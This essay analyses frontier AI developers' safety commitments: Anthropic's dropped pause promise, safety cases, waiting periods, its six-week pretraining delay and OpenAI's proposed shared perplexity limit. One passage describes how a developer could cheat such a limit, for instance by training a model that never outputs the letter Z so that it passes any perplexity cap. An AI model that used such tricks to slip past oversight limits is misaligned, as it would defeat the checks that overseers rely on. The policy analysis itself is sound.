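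The same points can support the opposite conclusion. If a company can't judge its own models fairly when the answer could hurt it, someone else could judge them and the consequences could stay in place. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to get an outside review only when it had heavily redacted a report on an extremely capable model. Karnofsky favours going slowly because few organisations are both competent and independent, and because an unfair reviewer could do damage that the company couldn't easily answer in public. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help such organisations develop by promising to work with them. The powers Anthropic gave its trust two months later go some way towards outside review, but the trust is still part of the company's own governance.

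Even without the pause, developers are under pressure to understate risk, because a finding of high risk could upset customers, investors and regulators. Admitting high risk now has fewer consequences for them, which should make their reports more honest, but it doesn't commit them to any particular response.

The last premise concerns motivation. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities did this work because everyone knew that the company had publicly set the goal. But staff understood the next level to require protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that without something close to a pause. He says the choice was between long shots that would probably waste effort and ordinary improvements that wouldn't meet the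 standard. That is why the company adopted a roadmap with goals that people believe they can reach.

Choosing goals because they are achievable is a good way to get work done, but it doesn't establish how much protection is enough. A company could meet every goal on its roadmap and still release a model that it can't keep safe. Anthropic met its first two goals, both fairly easy, within six weeks. Launching a research project doesn't make a model's weights safer until the project succeeds. Williams and Freund suggest firmer promises that would still be practical, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before the release of any model above a certain level.

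Critics have a simpler explanation, that Anthropic revised the policy because flexibility suits it. Anthropic let people believe that its promise was firm, then withdrew it when its leaders thought models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave a misleading impression, and takes some of the blame. He also concedes that the new policy can't force a company to write good reports. He is relying on staff who care about safety, and on pressure on other companies to match the best company's reports.

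The timing doesn't settle who is right. A company that gives in to commercial pressure will drop a rule shortly before it becomes expensive. So will a company that realises it expected a different future when it wrote the rule, because people look closely at what a rule requires when it is about to become expensive. Williams and Freund conclude that admitting the constraint is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't honour. They consider three options: pausing as promised, invoking the exception, or dropping the promise and explaining why. A fourth would have been a smaller promise, such as pausing for up to two months while outsiders examined the evidence. That would have cost far less than an open-ended pause and still given the company a deadline to prepare for.

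### Promises that need less foresight

Some commitments are worth keeping in almost any future. For example, testing models and publishing the results is useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, and is a small burden compared with a pause. But disclosure protects people only if someone acts on it, and readers see only what the company chooses to measure and leaves unredacted.

A developer can also limit how long a bad rule lasts by setting a date to review it. The review has to come soon when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples in six months. But a review also makes it easier for a company under pressure to weaken the rule. Requiring notice of changes offers some protection. If Anthropic had been required to give six months' notice before dropping its pause commitment, the change announced in February would have taken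 effect in late August, and the old rule would have covered any model that crossed a threshold before then.

Another approach is to keep protections in place until the developer makes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. The developer then doesn't have to predict which dangerous ability will come first. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as a goal, since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

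Committing in advance to a default response works well if the default is something like a filter on biology questions, which a company can leave in place for years. It is much harder if the default is to stop training, because the pause may last indefinitely. In a comment on a post about OpenAI's plans, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. A developer in that position will be tempted to accept a weak safety case, for the same reason it would have been tempted to waive a threshold.

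A developer can also act on a forecast before any test result, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 and OpenAI did with the High level in cybersecurity. Both responded by preparing protections, which would have become useful before long even if the forecast had been early. A forecast is a poorer basis for a pause because a false alarm would do more harm. And if the forecast is of a harm that the pause would prevent, it has the same circularity as a market price that triggers a safety measure.

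Finally, a developer can build in a fixed delay that doesn't depend on what a model can do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws to slow the use of AI to build better AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main mechanism, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A developer can apply such a delay without specifying in advance what would make a model dangerous, though someone still has to decide which models count as significantly more capable.

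### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which gives a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than were in place at the time. Amodei writes that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

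No published threshold required this either. Anthropic raised its own standard and then waited until it could meet that standard, nine months after dropping the implied promise to pause. That supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if the delay were longer or a rival were ahead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

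Outsiders also can't easily check how much the company gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. If the company had committed in advance, people could at least have compared its actions with what it had promised.

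Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the later run with better methods. The same model gives much larger effects for waiting periods, because they apply again to each new model:

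| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland assumes that the waiting period applies the whole time AI is speeding up AI research. He also assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

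Two or three days is a fair measure of how much the delay slows AI down, but Anthropic's stated aim was to have better security and alignment before it trained the model. The delay gives it six more weeks for that work. Whether that is enough depends on how long the work takes, which Amodei doesn't say in his passage on the delay.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is an if-then commitment, but he names no evidence that would trigger it, so nobody could tell whether the company had kept it. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the negotiations failed.

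### A limit shared by several companies

If companies would break a promise mainly because they fear falling behind, they could make it together. OpenAI proposed something of this kind in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

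Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, the prediction error in the scaling laws, so lower is better for both. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, on internal code excluded from the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. The typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token rises from 37 to 47 percent between these two losses.

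Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability is about 50 percent. He writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central passage, which proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow the first.

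A limit on perplexity could let developers agree to stop without first agreeing on which ability is dangerous, but they would still need to decide where to set it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A limit at 0.70 might therefore come well before the next dangerous ability or just after it.

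A limit on pretraining also doesn't cover anything done to a model afterwards. According to The Rupture Brief, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of its progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning models.

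In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did overall (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would move staff and computing power to the stages the cap didn't cover. Kaplan warns that pushing companies towards more reinforcement learning may be more dangerous than letting them improve pretraining.

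Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because each company measures loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −ln *p* of 100 over the passage. If one company's system splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, their losses are 1.00 and 0.77, so the second model looks far closer to the limit although it is no better. Davidmanheim thinks this effect would make Anthropic's models look too advanced in a naive comparison. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models in the example the same loss, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data.

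They are more worried about cheating. A company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any perplexity limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better methods while the limit holds. Those methods would build up unused until someone stole them or the companies lifted the limit, and progress could then jump. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a proposal that also limited this build-up, but they think the current one would still help because it would gain time and establish a standard that companies could improve.

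A shared limit removes the fear of falling behind only if each company believes the others will keep to it. Karnofsky doubts this is possible at present, because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also points out that developers know little about their competitors' unreleased models. Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators who work inside the companies and could supply some of that knowledge. Larsen and colleagues likewise want a reasonable third party to decide who has crossed the limit, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.
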